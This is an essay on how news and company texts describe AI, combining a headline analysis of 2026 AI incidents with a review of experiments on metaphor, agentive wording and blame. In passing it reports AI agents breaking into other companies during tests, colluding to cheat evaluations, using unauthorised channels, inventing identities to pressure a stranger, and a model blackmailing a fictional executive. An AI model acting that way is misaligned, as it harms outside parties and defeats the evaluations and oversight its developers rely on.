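Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender studied scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts for a 2026 article in the journal *First Monday*. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI*, summarises their eight categories:

- a thinker, which learns or believes;
- the products of thinking, such as skills;
- emotion, as when a model "struggles";
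- communication, such as answering or explaining;
- an agent that helps or facilitates;
- a human role, such as tutor or assistant;
- names and personal pronouns;
- biological metaphors, such as seeing or consuming.

These categories cover much more than mental verbs. "Escaped" and "attacked" would belong with the agents, "swarm" perhaps with the biological metaphors, and "rogue" fits best as a disreputable human role. Most of the examples in the summary are flattering, which fits the three researchers' main worry that companies oversell their products, but the same categories can describe language that makes AI sound dangerous.

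In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) pay particular attention to wording that presents AI as an agent. They object to sentences like "ChatGPT helps the students" because these put the system "in the driver's seat" and obscure the people who build and use it. Glessmer summarizes their remedy as making people the subject, as in "the students used ChatGPT".

### Who did it, according to the grammar

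*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grammatical subject matters because a verb gives roles to the nouns around it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" makes ChatGPT the one speaking, and readers may then picture a speaker with intentions. The researchers add that grammar may only strengthen this tendency, not cause it.

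Being the subject is not enough to make something an agent with intentions. In "the storm destroyed the bridge", the storm is the subject and nobody suspects it of a motive. So it helps to check a headline in three ways:

- Who is the subject of the verb that describes the harmful act?
- Does the company appear, and what is it doing?
- Does the verb imply intent? A rough test is whether one could use it of a storm or a gas. Gas can escape from a pipe, but it cannot collude.

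The second check matters because a writer can describe the same event with or without the agent and the company responsible for it. "An agent hacked Hugging Face" mentions the agent but not the company. "Hugging Face was hacked" mentions neither. "OpenAI ran a test in which its agents hacked Hugging Face" mentions both.

Swapping the subject, as with the students, can make a sentence false. "OpenAI used its agents to hack Hugging Face" makes a human organisation the actor, but it wrongly implies that OpenAI intended the attack. The Conversation (2026) published advice not to make AI the subject of a sentence "when it is actually a tool". That advice doesn't apply here, because nobody was using the July agents as a tool for attacking Hugging Face.

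A better solution is to say what the company did and what its AI system did. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that responsibility looks less clear when writers say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. For example, "OpenAI switched off safeguards for a test, and its agents broke into another company" describes both the agents' conduct and the company's.

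The table applies the three checks to eight headlines about the 2026 incidents. The headlines are examples, not a representative sample, because most come from stories whose wording or subject had already attracted attention. Another eight could give different totals.

| Headline | Who performs the act | Where the company or institute appears | Does the verb imply intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control" (Associated Press, on ABC News) | Models | As the speaker | Not by itself, since a boat can break free, but "rogue" adds it |
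| "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" (DW) | A model | As speaker and owner | Yes |
| "OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack" (Scientific American) | An agent | As speaker and owner | "Went rogue" does, "triggering" does not |
| "Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared" (The Daily Beast) | AI | Nowhere | Not by itself, but "rogue" adds it |
| "Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing" (PBS) | Models | As speaker and owner | Yes |
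| "Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident" (Washington Examiner) | Agents | In the agents' description | Yes |
| "1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations" (SC Magazine UK) | Agents | In the agents' description | Yes, strongly |
| "AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing" (Civil Service World) | Nobody | As the speaker | No |

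AI performs the act in seven of the eight headlines. The complaint that such headlines leave out the company is true only of the Daily Beast's. The others mention the company or institute, but only as a speaker. "Admits" at least suggests that OpenAI had something to answer for. None of the eight mentions a decision by the people who ran the tests.

A verb can imply intent without overstating what happened. "Colluded to cheat" implies more planning than any other verb in the table, yet it fits fairly well with METR's record of agents dividing up work that they had noted was against the rules. "Escapes human control" implies less planning but is a much stronger claim about what people could still do. The mildest headline, "unsanctioned incident", is also the least informative, because a reader would not guess from it that an agent had invented several identities to put pressure on a stranger.

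### What the press borrowed and what it added

OpenAI's statement of 21 July used the phrases "hyperfocused" and "extreme lengths", but headline writers replaced them with "rogue", "broke free" and "escapes". Several put these words after "OpenAI says". This is legitimate in principle, because without quotation marks the form reports a speaker's meaning rather than their exact words. But readers cannot tell that "rogue" was a paraphrase, and a company's apparent admission that its product rebelled is bigger news than its description of the product as too focused.

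The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the other reports. OpenAI's "collective" became a "swarm" in some stories, though METR had used that word too. Anthropic wrote that its models "did what their evaluation asked", while Fortune described Claude as breaking out. However, the press did borrow "warning shot", one of the more dramatic phrases in OpenAI's August report.

The additions are mostly words for disobedience and escape. The companies' texts already described AI as an actor. In OpenAI's summary the models "communicated through unauthorized channels", and in Anthropic's account a model "believed" that a public registry was part of a simulation. Under the categories of Inie and her colleagues, the first is communication and the second is thinking. Ryazanov and colleagues wrote that much of the human-like language in earlier coverage was arguably inherited from research papers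 and industry press releases.

This wording is convenient for companies, but it is also hard to avoid. The agents did send the messages, and an incident report that never made them the subject of a verb would be very hard to read.

The long reports also sometimes make people the subject, as when OpenAI described what its incident leaders had not realised. Some news stories did the same, but the Associated Press mentioned the people who switched off the safeguards only well below its headline. Researchers and readers who looked only at headlines would miss these people.

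## Experiments on whether a metaphor changes readers' minds

Long before the break-ins of 2026, psychologists were testing how readers respond to different wordings of stories about crime, immigration and accidents. Much of the case that metaphors sway readers rests on these experiments. Some of the effects hold up, but the most famous one turned out to be much smaller than it first looked.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

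Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half of the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do about crime.

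The two psychologists had already asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. People wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source, stop the spread and teach residents better hygiene. If readers think about crime in the same way, those who read about a beast should think of police and prisons, and those who read about a virus should think of causes such as poverty and poor schools. Roughly as predicted, enforcement was the main suggestion of 74 per cent of the students who read about a beast and 56 per cent of those who read about a virus.

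In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the versions differed by only one word, in the sentence "Crime is a beast/virus ravaging the city of Addison". The gap was almost as large, at 71 against 54 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether the word "beast" affects people's answers simply by making them think of hunting and cages. They had 236 people supply a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report with neither word in it. The two groups answered almost identically (64 and 65 per cent for enforcement), so the word seems to have an effect only when it describes crime.

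The metaphor's effect also depended on its position. When it came in the first sentence, 40 per cent of the beast group and 22 per cent of the virus group chose the police or the prisons as the part of Addison's problem to investigate. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that an early metaphor affects how readers understand whatever follows. For example, readers thinking of infection may understand the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" differently from readers thinking of wild animals. If they are right, a metaphor should have the most effect in a headline.

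Only 3 per cent of the students identified the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported the same lack of awareness when people chose from a list of policies. Asking readers whether the word "rogue" affected them would therefore be a poor way to measure its effect.

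The 2011 study became famous for claiming that one metaphor moved opinion more than party loyalty did. In two of its experiments, changing the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by 8 points.

### A replication that found nothing

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found several problems with this design. It had no version with a plain word in place of the metaphor and no measure of readers' views before they read the report. The "one-word" report also contained other phrases, such as "in good shape" and "succumbed to", that could reinforce either metaphor.

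They therefore added a version that began "Crime is a problem" and wrote another set of reports without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked people for their views both before and after reading. The first experiment had 253 Dutch readers, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 American readers. They made the last one much larger because the first three had little chance of detecting a small effect.

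The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, Steen and colleagues scored each reader from 0 (both favourite measures were social reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). The average was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem", so readers of the "beast" version were, if anything, slightly less keen on enforcement.

Reading the report seemed to change people's views, whichever word it contained. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Some of this rise may be due to a difference between the questions, since the first asked about the country's top ten cities and the second about Addison, where crime had just risen sharply. A person could want more police in Addison without changing their mind about crime in general. But if the result carries over to AI, news of the July attack would have alarmed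 readers however it was worded.

### The trouble with neighbourhood watch

The reply came a year later. In Steen's experiments, readers had ranked five measures:

- more street patrols;
- longer prison sentences;
- better education and after-school programmes;
- welfare programmes and jobs;
- neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach.

Steen and colleagues had counted the last of these as enforcement, as the earlier studies did. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, argued that readers no longer saw it that way. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), its average rating fell from 59 among 35 people in 2011 to 37 among 242 people in 2014, while ratings of the other four measures barely changed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention news about race and policing in those years as a possible reason.

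They reclassified neighbourhood watch as reform and combined data from Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. Enforcement was the first choice of 34.0 per cent of beast readers and 29.6 per cent of virus readers, a difference in the direction they had predicted. Under the old classification, virus readers in the combined data had chosen enforcement first more often than beast readers.

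This defence of the effect is not very convincing, because the whole difference comes from the disputed measure, neighbourhood watch. It was the first choice of 32 per cent of readers given the virus metaphor and 20 per cent of those given the beast metaphor. Among people who chose any of the other four measures, 43 per cent chose enforcement under both metaphors. A measure that combines looking out for burglars with "community outreach" would also be hard to classify in any year. Nor would a straight comparison of 34.0 with 29.6 per cent be statistically significant. The effect reached significance in a model that also took account of factors such as age, sex and party.

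Their other new experiment is better evidence, because it left out neighbourhood watch. The 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor. The difference was narrowly significant (p = .039, where the usual threshold is .05).

The size of such effects can be compared with a measure called Cohen's *w*:

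w = √(χ² / N)

Here N is the number of people, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far their answers differ from what one would expect if the wording made no difference. By convention, an effect size of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The effect size was about 0.18 in the first experiment of 2011 and 0.09 in the two-option experiment of 2015.

The table gives the share of readers who favoured enforcement.

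| Experiment | Readers | What they did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several phrases | 485 | Suggested a solution | 74% | 56% |
| Same study, one word | 253 | Suggested a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Same study, word not applied to crime | 236 | Suggested a solution | 64% | 65% |
| Same study, one word at the start | 178 | Chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
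| Same study, one word at the end | 172 | Chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, largest experiment, original classification | 697, without the "problem" group | Ranked five measures (first choice shown) | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, two options | 521 | Chose one of two measures | 61% | 53% |

The two teams also disagreed about method. Thibodeau and Boroditsky thought even the largest of Steen's experiments might be too small, since it divided readers among six versions of the report. They also argued that "problem" is less vivid than "beast" as well as less metaphorical, so it is not a neutral substitute. Anyone comparing "rogue" with "malfunctioning" would face the same difficulty.

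But the results are closer to each other than the papers' titles suggest. Steen and colleagues claimed only that nobody had worked out when metaphors influence reasoning, not that they never do. Thibodeau and Boroditsky still found an effect, but it was small, and the earlier comparison with party loyalty no longer held. In the two-option experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap of 22 points, while the metaphor accounted for about 8 points.

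### Averages across many experiments

The dispute over the beast and virus metaphors concerns a single topic, so it helps to pool results from many. In 2002 the communication researchers Pradeep Sopory and James Price Dillard pooled experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. The average correlation between using a metaphor and persuading the audience was 0.07. If half of all readers end up agreeing with a message, that corresponds to about 53 or 54 per cent agreeing with the metaphor and 46 or 47 per cent without it.

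The correlation rose to 0.42 under the best conditions, when a message used a single new metaphor early on to describe a familiar subject. "Rogue" in a headline comes early, but the word is old, and AI agents were not a familiar subject to most newspaper readers in July 2026.

The later meta-analysis *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) distinguishes metaphors that consist of particular words from metaphors that work at the level of concepts. According to the paper, earlier overviews had mostly covered the first kind. A headline containing "rogue" is an example of the first kind. An article that tells the whole July incident as a prison break, with guards, tunnels and a manhunt, seems closer to the second, and the average result of single-word experiments may be a poor guide to its effect.

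Experimenters may also have been testing fairly mild language. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review with a sample of 109, found that metaphors in studies of real political texts were typically more negative and more extreme than those in experiments. Laboratory results could understate the effect of the harshest language. But people who study harsh language without testing it on readers can easily overrate its effect. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a long review of framing research, warn that people are drawn to "fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language".

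### Migrants as vermin

Some of the harshest metaphors in ordinary news, such as "swarm", are applied to migrants. Shantal Marshall, a psychologist at Nevada State College, gave a less obvious example to KNPR (2019), a Nevada public radio station. A reporter can write that people "hurry across the border" or "scurry across" it. Both verbs describe quick movement, but "scurry" suggests rats or mice.

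Marshall and Shapiro (2018), in *When "Scurry" vs. "Hurry" Makes the Difference*, report three studies of metaphors that liken immigrants to vermin. The first found that metaphors in current American discussion of unauthorised immigrants readily bring vermin to mind. In the second, people read a news article about immigrants that contained these metaphors, and those who identified more strongly as American felt more disgust. In the third, people read a similar article, and those who identified more strongly as American were more supportive of strict immigration policies. Whether readers were conservative or liberal did not matter in the same way.

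Marshall and Shapiro found that the effect of vermin words such as "scurry" on readers' attitudes toward immigrants depends on how much being American matters to the reader. The words may have no effect on a reader who cares little about nationality. The study is often retold without this condition, as a finding that vermin words turn readers against immigrants.

In *How Dehumanization Influences Attitudes toward Immigrants*, Utych (2017) found in experiments that language likening immigrants to vermin or disease made attitudes to immigration more negative. He attributes this to anger and disgust. That seems plausible, but it is harder to prove that an emotion caused an opinion than that a text did, because the experimenter controls only the text. Brown, Keefer and colleagues, in *Is the Cure a Wall?*, also found that describing immigration as a disease hardened attitudes, but only under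 certain conditions.

None of this shows that such words lead to violence. Utych told KNPR that dehumanising language makes it easier for people to accept violence and even genocide, but he was referring to history and earlier research. The station noted that he had not tested whether disease metaphors have that effect.

### "She had ignited the napkin!"

Blame can shift without any metaphor. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) had 236 students read about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version, she "flopped her napkin" onto a candle, "toppled the candle" and "overturned the table". In the other, her napkin flopped onto the candle, the candle toppled and the table overturned. The first version is *agentive*, meaning that a person is the subject of the verbs that describe the damage.

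Readers of the agentive version blamed Mrs Smith more, rating her blame at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.0 in the other group. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689. The difference in blame was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53), far larger than any effect in the later crime experiments.

The higher payment may have followed from the greater blame, so in a second study Fausey and Boroditsky told 179 students that an independent panel had already rated Mrs Smith's blame as low, medium or high. The wording still made a difference of $153 in payments. The panel's rating had a much larger effect, with average payments rising from $426 at the low rating to $974 at the high one.

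A third study used an event that nearly everyone knew, the singer Justin Timberlake exposing Janet Jackson's breast on live television at the 2004 Super Bowl. Among 589 online participants, those who read that he "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" assigned him 39 per cent of the blame, while those who read that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore" assigned him 30 per cent. The difference remained whether participants watched the video before or after reading.

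This effect has replicated better than those of the beast and virus metaphors, at least in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant studies with a large sample of Americans and got the original results. In Croatian, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* (Posavec), a Croatian follow-up with more kinds of accident, found an effect on blame for only some of the accidents and again none on the penalty.

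These experiments change more than one word, however. The agentive account of the fire repeatedly makes Mrs Smith the cause of the damage in one paragraph. It arguably also contains more information, since "she toppled the candle" means that she knocked it over, while "the candle toppled" leaves open whether somebody else bumped the table. Readers who blame her more after the agentive version may be reasoning sensibly from what they were told. The Timberlake study partly answers this objection, because people who had seen the video could judge for themselves.

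The figures from that study are also relevant to the complaint that making AI the subject of a headline takes blame away from the company. Participants divided 100 per cent of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. The agentive wording raised Timberlake's share by about 8 points and lowered the share of chance by about 9, while Jackson's share hardly changed. By analogy, "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face" might make the event seem less like an accident without excusing OpenAI, although only experiments with texts about AI can settle that.

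### What to expect from one word

The experiments suggest that changing a single word in a news story shifts readers' choices between two answers by zero to about eight percentage points shortly after reading. The upper figure comes from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's two-option experiment, which compared "beast" with "virus". Those words push readers in opposite directions, so the difference between them should be larger than the difference between either word and a neutral one. If "rogue" works as "beast" does, replacing it with "unauthorised" might change the answer of about one reader in 25, and it might well change nobody's.

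Several wording changes that influence readers in the same direction could have a larger effect, as they did for Mrs Smith. A story in which rogue agents break free, storm a company's servers and cover their tracks makes the agents the subject of each harmful act.

A shift of a few points may still matter when millions of people read the same headline, but it may also fade by the next morning. The crime experiments measured opinions once, a few minutes after people read one short text. People who followed the news in the summer of 2026 saw "rogue" repeatedly, along with objections to it in other stories. Repetition could strengthen the effect or make the word so ordinary that readers stop noticing it.

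### Migrants and software as targets

The word "swarm" may not be equally harmful when applied to refugees and to programs, because the two cases differ in several ways.

Calling a program a rogue gives it human qualities that it may not have, whereas calling people vermin dehumanizes them. Disgust, which explains much of the effect in the immigration studies, is an unlikely reaction to software. Readers are more likely to feel fear and to believe that somebody other than the company is responsible. The effect that Marshall and Shapiro found also depended on national identity, which has no obvious counterpart here, except perhaps a strong sense of being human among some readers.

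The vermin metaphor also has a history. *Animals vs. Armies*, a study of anti-immigration language, describes a 1939 cartoon from a Viennese newspaper that shows Jews as rats being swept from Germany's doorstep. Readers who know this history may recoil from the metaphor, while others may find that it fits their existing prejudices. "Rogue AI" draws on films and novels instead, and the most it can harm its target is by giving readers a false impression of a product.

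The metaphors differ in accuracy as well. No group of migrants resembles an infestation of rats in any way that matters to policy. "Swarm" fits the Hugging Face agents in some respects, so any extra worry it causes readers may be partly justified.

Metaphors may affect readers' views of software more than their views of crime. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors influence people only when they need them to understand the subject. Most people already know what crime is and have views on how to reduce it, which might be why describing it as a beast or a virus had so little effect in the experiments. Far fewer people know how an AI agent works, and those who don't may have to rely on the "rogue" metaphor to understand one.

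## Experiments on how AI is described

If people rely on a metaphor most when they know little about its subject, wording should matter more in texts about AI than in reports about crime. Experiments on descriptions of AI give this idea mixed support. Wording has had little measurable effect on what readers think of AI in general, but in some studies it has changed whom they hold responsible.

### Five packets of articles

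Between January and May 2026, shortly before the July break-ins became news, Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five packets of articles. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815.

Four of the packets contained neutral explanatory articles, seven or eight pages in all. Two were about language models and two about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. For each subject, the researchers edited the same articles into an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. To make a sentence plainer, they chose a less human verb ("processes" instead of "thinks") or presented the system as a tool that people use. For example, the anthropomorphic packet on language models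 included the phrase "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain packet had "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them".

The fifth packet, labelled "Doomsday", consisted of unedited excerpts from three alarming texts: the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues; a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI; and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive.

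The questions covered five subjects, which gave 13 outcomes in all:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm (people ranked the user, the developer and the AI system in short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours);
- whether humans may lose control of AI;
- whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other people;
- how much safety testing can achieve;
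- whether AI is good or bad for society.

The researchers compared how much each group's answers changed, not just its final answers. This was sensible because, before reading anything, people assigned to the anthropomorphic packet on language models already rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points more favourably, on a five-point scale, than those assigned to the plain packet.

### Seven to one against an effect

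When an ordinary significance test finds nothing, the reason may be that the wording had no effect or that the experiment had too few readers. Hou and colleagues wanted to tell these apart, so they used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor = P(results, if wording has an effect) / P(results, if it has none)

A Bayes factor of 1 means both hypotheses predict the results equally well. Hou and colleagues count anything above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect and anything above 10 as strong. Values below one third are evidence for no effect, and values between one third and 3 are inconclusive.

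For the statements about losing control, with both technologies combined, the Bayes factor was 0.14, which means the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who initially thought both hypotheses equally likely should now be about 88 per cent confident that there was no effect.

The combined results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings. They were inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

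The language-model packets are closer to the subject of rogue agents than the recommendation packets, but their results are less clear. For loss of control, the results were only 1.94 times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one, which is inconclusive. Relative to where they started, readers of the anthropomorphic version ended up 0.12 points more worried than readers of the plain version. Judging by the published p-value, the margin of error is about 0.16 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or could exceed a quarter of a point.

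A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect researchers expect. Hou and colleagues assumed that, if wording mattered, an effect of less than half a point was about twice as likely as a larger one. When they reran the analysis with a quarter of a point instead, the Bayes factor fell from 1.94 to 1.09, which is practically no evidence either way. The second analysis may be more relevant, because the later crime experiments suggest that any effect of wording is likely to be small.

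None of the 13 outcomes measured whether participants believed AI has thoughts or intentions, so it is hard to tell whether the wording failed to change how they thought of AI or changed it without affecting their opinions. In a writing task that bears on this question, participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases in their descriptions. For the language-model packets, there was strong evidence (almost 18 to 1) that the two versions had the same effect on how people wrote. Perhaps most people already have a settled way of talking about chatbots that a few pages of reading will not change.

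Plain wording may also make a text harder to get through. Each language-model packet went to 200 people, and the researchers excluded 38 readers of the plain version and 25 of the anthropomorphic one. The difference could be chance, and exclusions were nearly equal for the recommendation packets (10 and 9). But "the model outputs an answer" is slightly harder to read than "the model answers", and several pages of such sentences could tire a reader.

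### What the alarming articles changed

The Doomsday packet had a much larger effect. Its readers' view of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points (Bayes factor 147,324), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 36.87). For the other 11 outcomes, the evidence favoured no change on three and was inconclusive on eight.

The two large effects show that one reading session can change opinions, so the weak results for anthropomorphic wording don't mean the method was incapable of detecting a change. But the effects don't show what in the packet changed people's minds. The packet compares AI to nuclear weapons, reports a blackmail attempt and has a section headed "Rogue AIs". Without a calmer version of the same material to compare it with, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the language rather than the content.

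Surprisingly, this packet had no clear effect on fear of losing control, perhaps because the researchers changed the questions. Before reading, people responded to fairly mild statements, for example that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they responded to stronger ones, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. It takes more worry to agree with the stronger statements, so average agreement would probably have fallen even if nobody had read anything.

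| Packet | Change in agreement with statements about losing control |
|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | −0.14 |

Hou and colleagues tested whether the Doomsday group's change differed from zero, but comparing it with the changes in the other groups is more informative. Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, about 0.2 points less than among readers of the language-model packets. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large would seldom arise by chance, so the alarming articles probably increased fear of losing control.

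In the same table, agreement fell by about 0.37 points more among readers of the recommendation packets than among readers of the language-model packets. That is about three times the largest gap between an anthropomorphic packet and its plain version. The topic of the articles mattered more than whether they used anthropomorphic language.

Hou and colleagues also report that people who read the Doomsday packet used more anthropomorphic language in their writing. They call the evidence strong, but their Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds. Unless the number is a misprint, the experiment does not establish that alarming articles lead readers to describe AI in more human terms.

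### Labels and trust

Earlier experiments measured trust instead of fear. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products and asked 954 people which of two similar ones they would trust more. They randomly gave one product in each pair an anthropomorphic description and the other a plain one. When choosing for themselves, people picked the product with the anthropomorphic description 51 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from the 50 per cent expected if the wording had no effect.

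Preferences varied somewhat by product. People somewhat preferred the anthropomorphic wording for personal assistants and recommendation systems. For drones, they preferred the plain wording in one study, but not when the researchers repeated it with a different kind of anthropomorphic language. Many participants explained their choice by what could go wrong. "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people," one wrote. Some distrusted both products and picked the less dangerous one, so a choice between two products may be a poor measure of trust in either.

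Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the effect of a reassuring word, "trustworthy". They gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", followed by three stories about systems that help drivers. They expected people to blame a "trustworthy" system less, but average blame was almost the same for both labels, at 3.50 and 3.52 on a five-point scale.

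The word "trustworthy" made people more likely to agree that such systems care about their well-being. However, they had read in the definition that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so some may have been repeating that. People in this group also thought the system would be easier to learn, but the difference was only just significant (p = .048). This was one of eight questions, and if the questions were independent and there were no real effects, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one passing the usual threshold for significance.

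Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, found clearer effects. They compared ten terms for systems that make or support decisions, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". In their first experiment, with 397 people, they varied only the term and asked about six properties, such as how complex the system was and whether humans could control it. In the second, with 622 people, they replaced the word "algorithm" with other terms in stories from a well-known study of algorithms that hire, schedule and assess workers. The term affected how people perceived some of the systems' properties, including complexity, and some of their evaluations, including trust.

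These results may differ from those of Hou and colleagues because participants had different amounts of information. In the first experiment by Langer and colleagues, participants received a term and almost nothing more, so they had to rely on what it suggested. Participants in Hou's experiment read several pages about how the technology works. People who read only a headline are more like Langer's participants, while people who read a long article are more like Hou's. If this explanation is right, a word like "rogue" may have the most effect on people who read the least.

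### Who gets the blame

In 2018 a portrait made with a machine-learning program sold for $432,500 at the auction house Christie's, which had advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, a group of Parisian artists who had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code Obvious had apparently reused, received nothing.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment on this case. About 320 people read a story about an AI-generated artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist itself.

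People who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When they divided a prize or a fine of $400,000 among the humans, they also gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one. Judging by the published test statistics, the effects on responsibility were about a third of a standard deviation, larger than in the later crime experiments but smaller than the difference in blame for Mrs Smith's fire. The paper's p-value for the AI's responsibility (.0004) does not match its test statistic, which implies about .01, but the result is significant either way.

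As with Mrs Smith, readers may have been reasoning sensibly from the text, since a person who uses a tool has presumably done more of the work than one who starts an AI artist.

In this experiment, describing AI as an agent reduced the responsibility attributed to the person who used it and increased that attributed to the person who built it. Critics often say that such descriptions let companies escape blame. If the same pattern holds for AI agents, a hospital whose agent deletes patient records would benefit from the headline "AI agent deletes records", but the company that made the agent would not. OpenAI had built the agents it launched on the test in July, so in its case the two effects might partly cancel out.

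People can also hold a machine responsible without thinking of it as a person. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied driving assistants, including one that communicated only through touch, for example by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants held the assistant partly responsible, even though most later described it as a tool.

Petersen found that readers hold AI more responsible when a text describes it as an agent, which fits the result of Epstein and colleagues. Hou and colleagues found that anthropomorphic articles had no detectable effect on how people ranked responsibility, but their experiment had a different design. They varied general articles about AI and then asked about a restaurant's chatbot or a maths teacher's course material, whereas Epstein and colleagues varied the description of the event they asked about. Readers may well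 accept a writer's account of who did what in one story without applying it to the next.

### Why blame and fear may come apart

The experiments have found, roughly, that wording affects blame more than fear. One would expect this, because people need to know who did what to assign blame for an event, and the text is often their only source. They can judge whether AI is frightening from everything else they know, including their own use of it. However, the comparison is imperfect because no single experiment has measured both blame and fear after describing the same incident in different words.

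Blame for the machine and fear of AI could move in opposite directions. If a story explains that a company switched off its safeguards and ignored several warnings, a reader may blame the company more and the machine less, but become more afraid because they expect careless companies to build more powerful systems. Another reader may conclude from a story about a rogue program that the program is at fault, and feel reassured that other programs work as intended.

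Psychologists distinguish two dimensions of how people perceive minds. Freire and colleagues summarise these as *agency* (planning, self-control and moral action) and *experience* (feelings such as pain and pleasure). Blame probably depends mainly on agency, but fear doesn't require either, since people are afraid of floods and viruses. Removing words that make AI sound human from a story might therefore change whom readers blame without making them less worried.

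Plain wording may not remove the impression of agency either. Freire and colleagues describe a classic psychology experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and escape. Accounts of the July attack could have a similar effect, because agents that leave each other notes, divide up work and disguise their actions look purposeful even if the writer never says that they wanted anything.

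### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics also commonly complain that dramatic stories about AI distract people from the harm it already does, such as spreading false information or discriminating against job applicants. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

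Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. People were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks to begin with.

The experiments do not show whether catastrophic stories distract institutions from other concerns. A survey participant can worry about both discrimination and extinction, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited sitting days. To find out whether catastrophic stories displace others, researchers would need to examine what newspapers print and what politicians debate.

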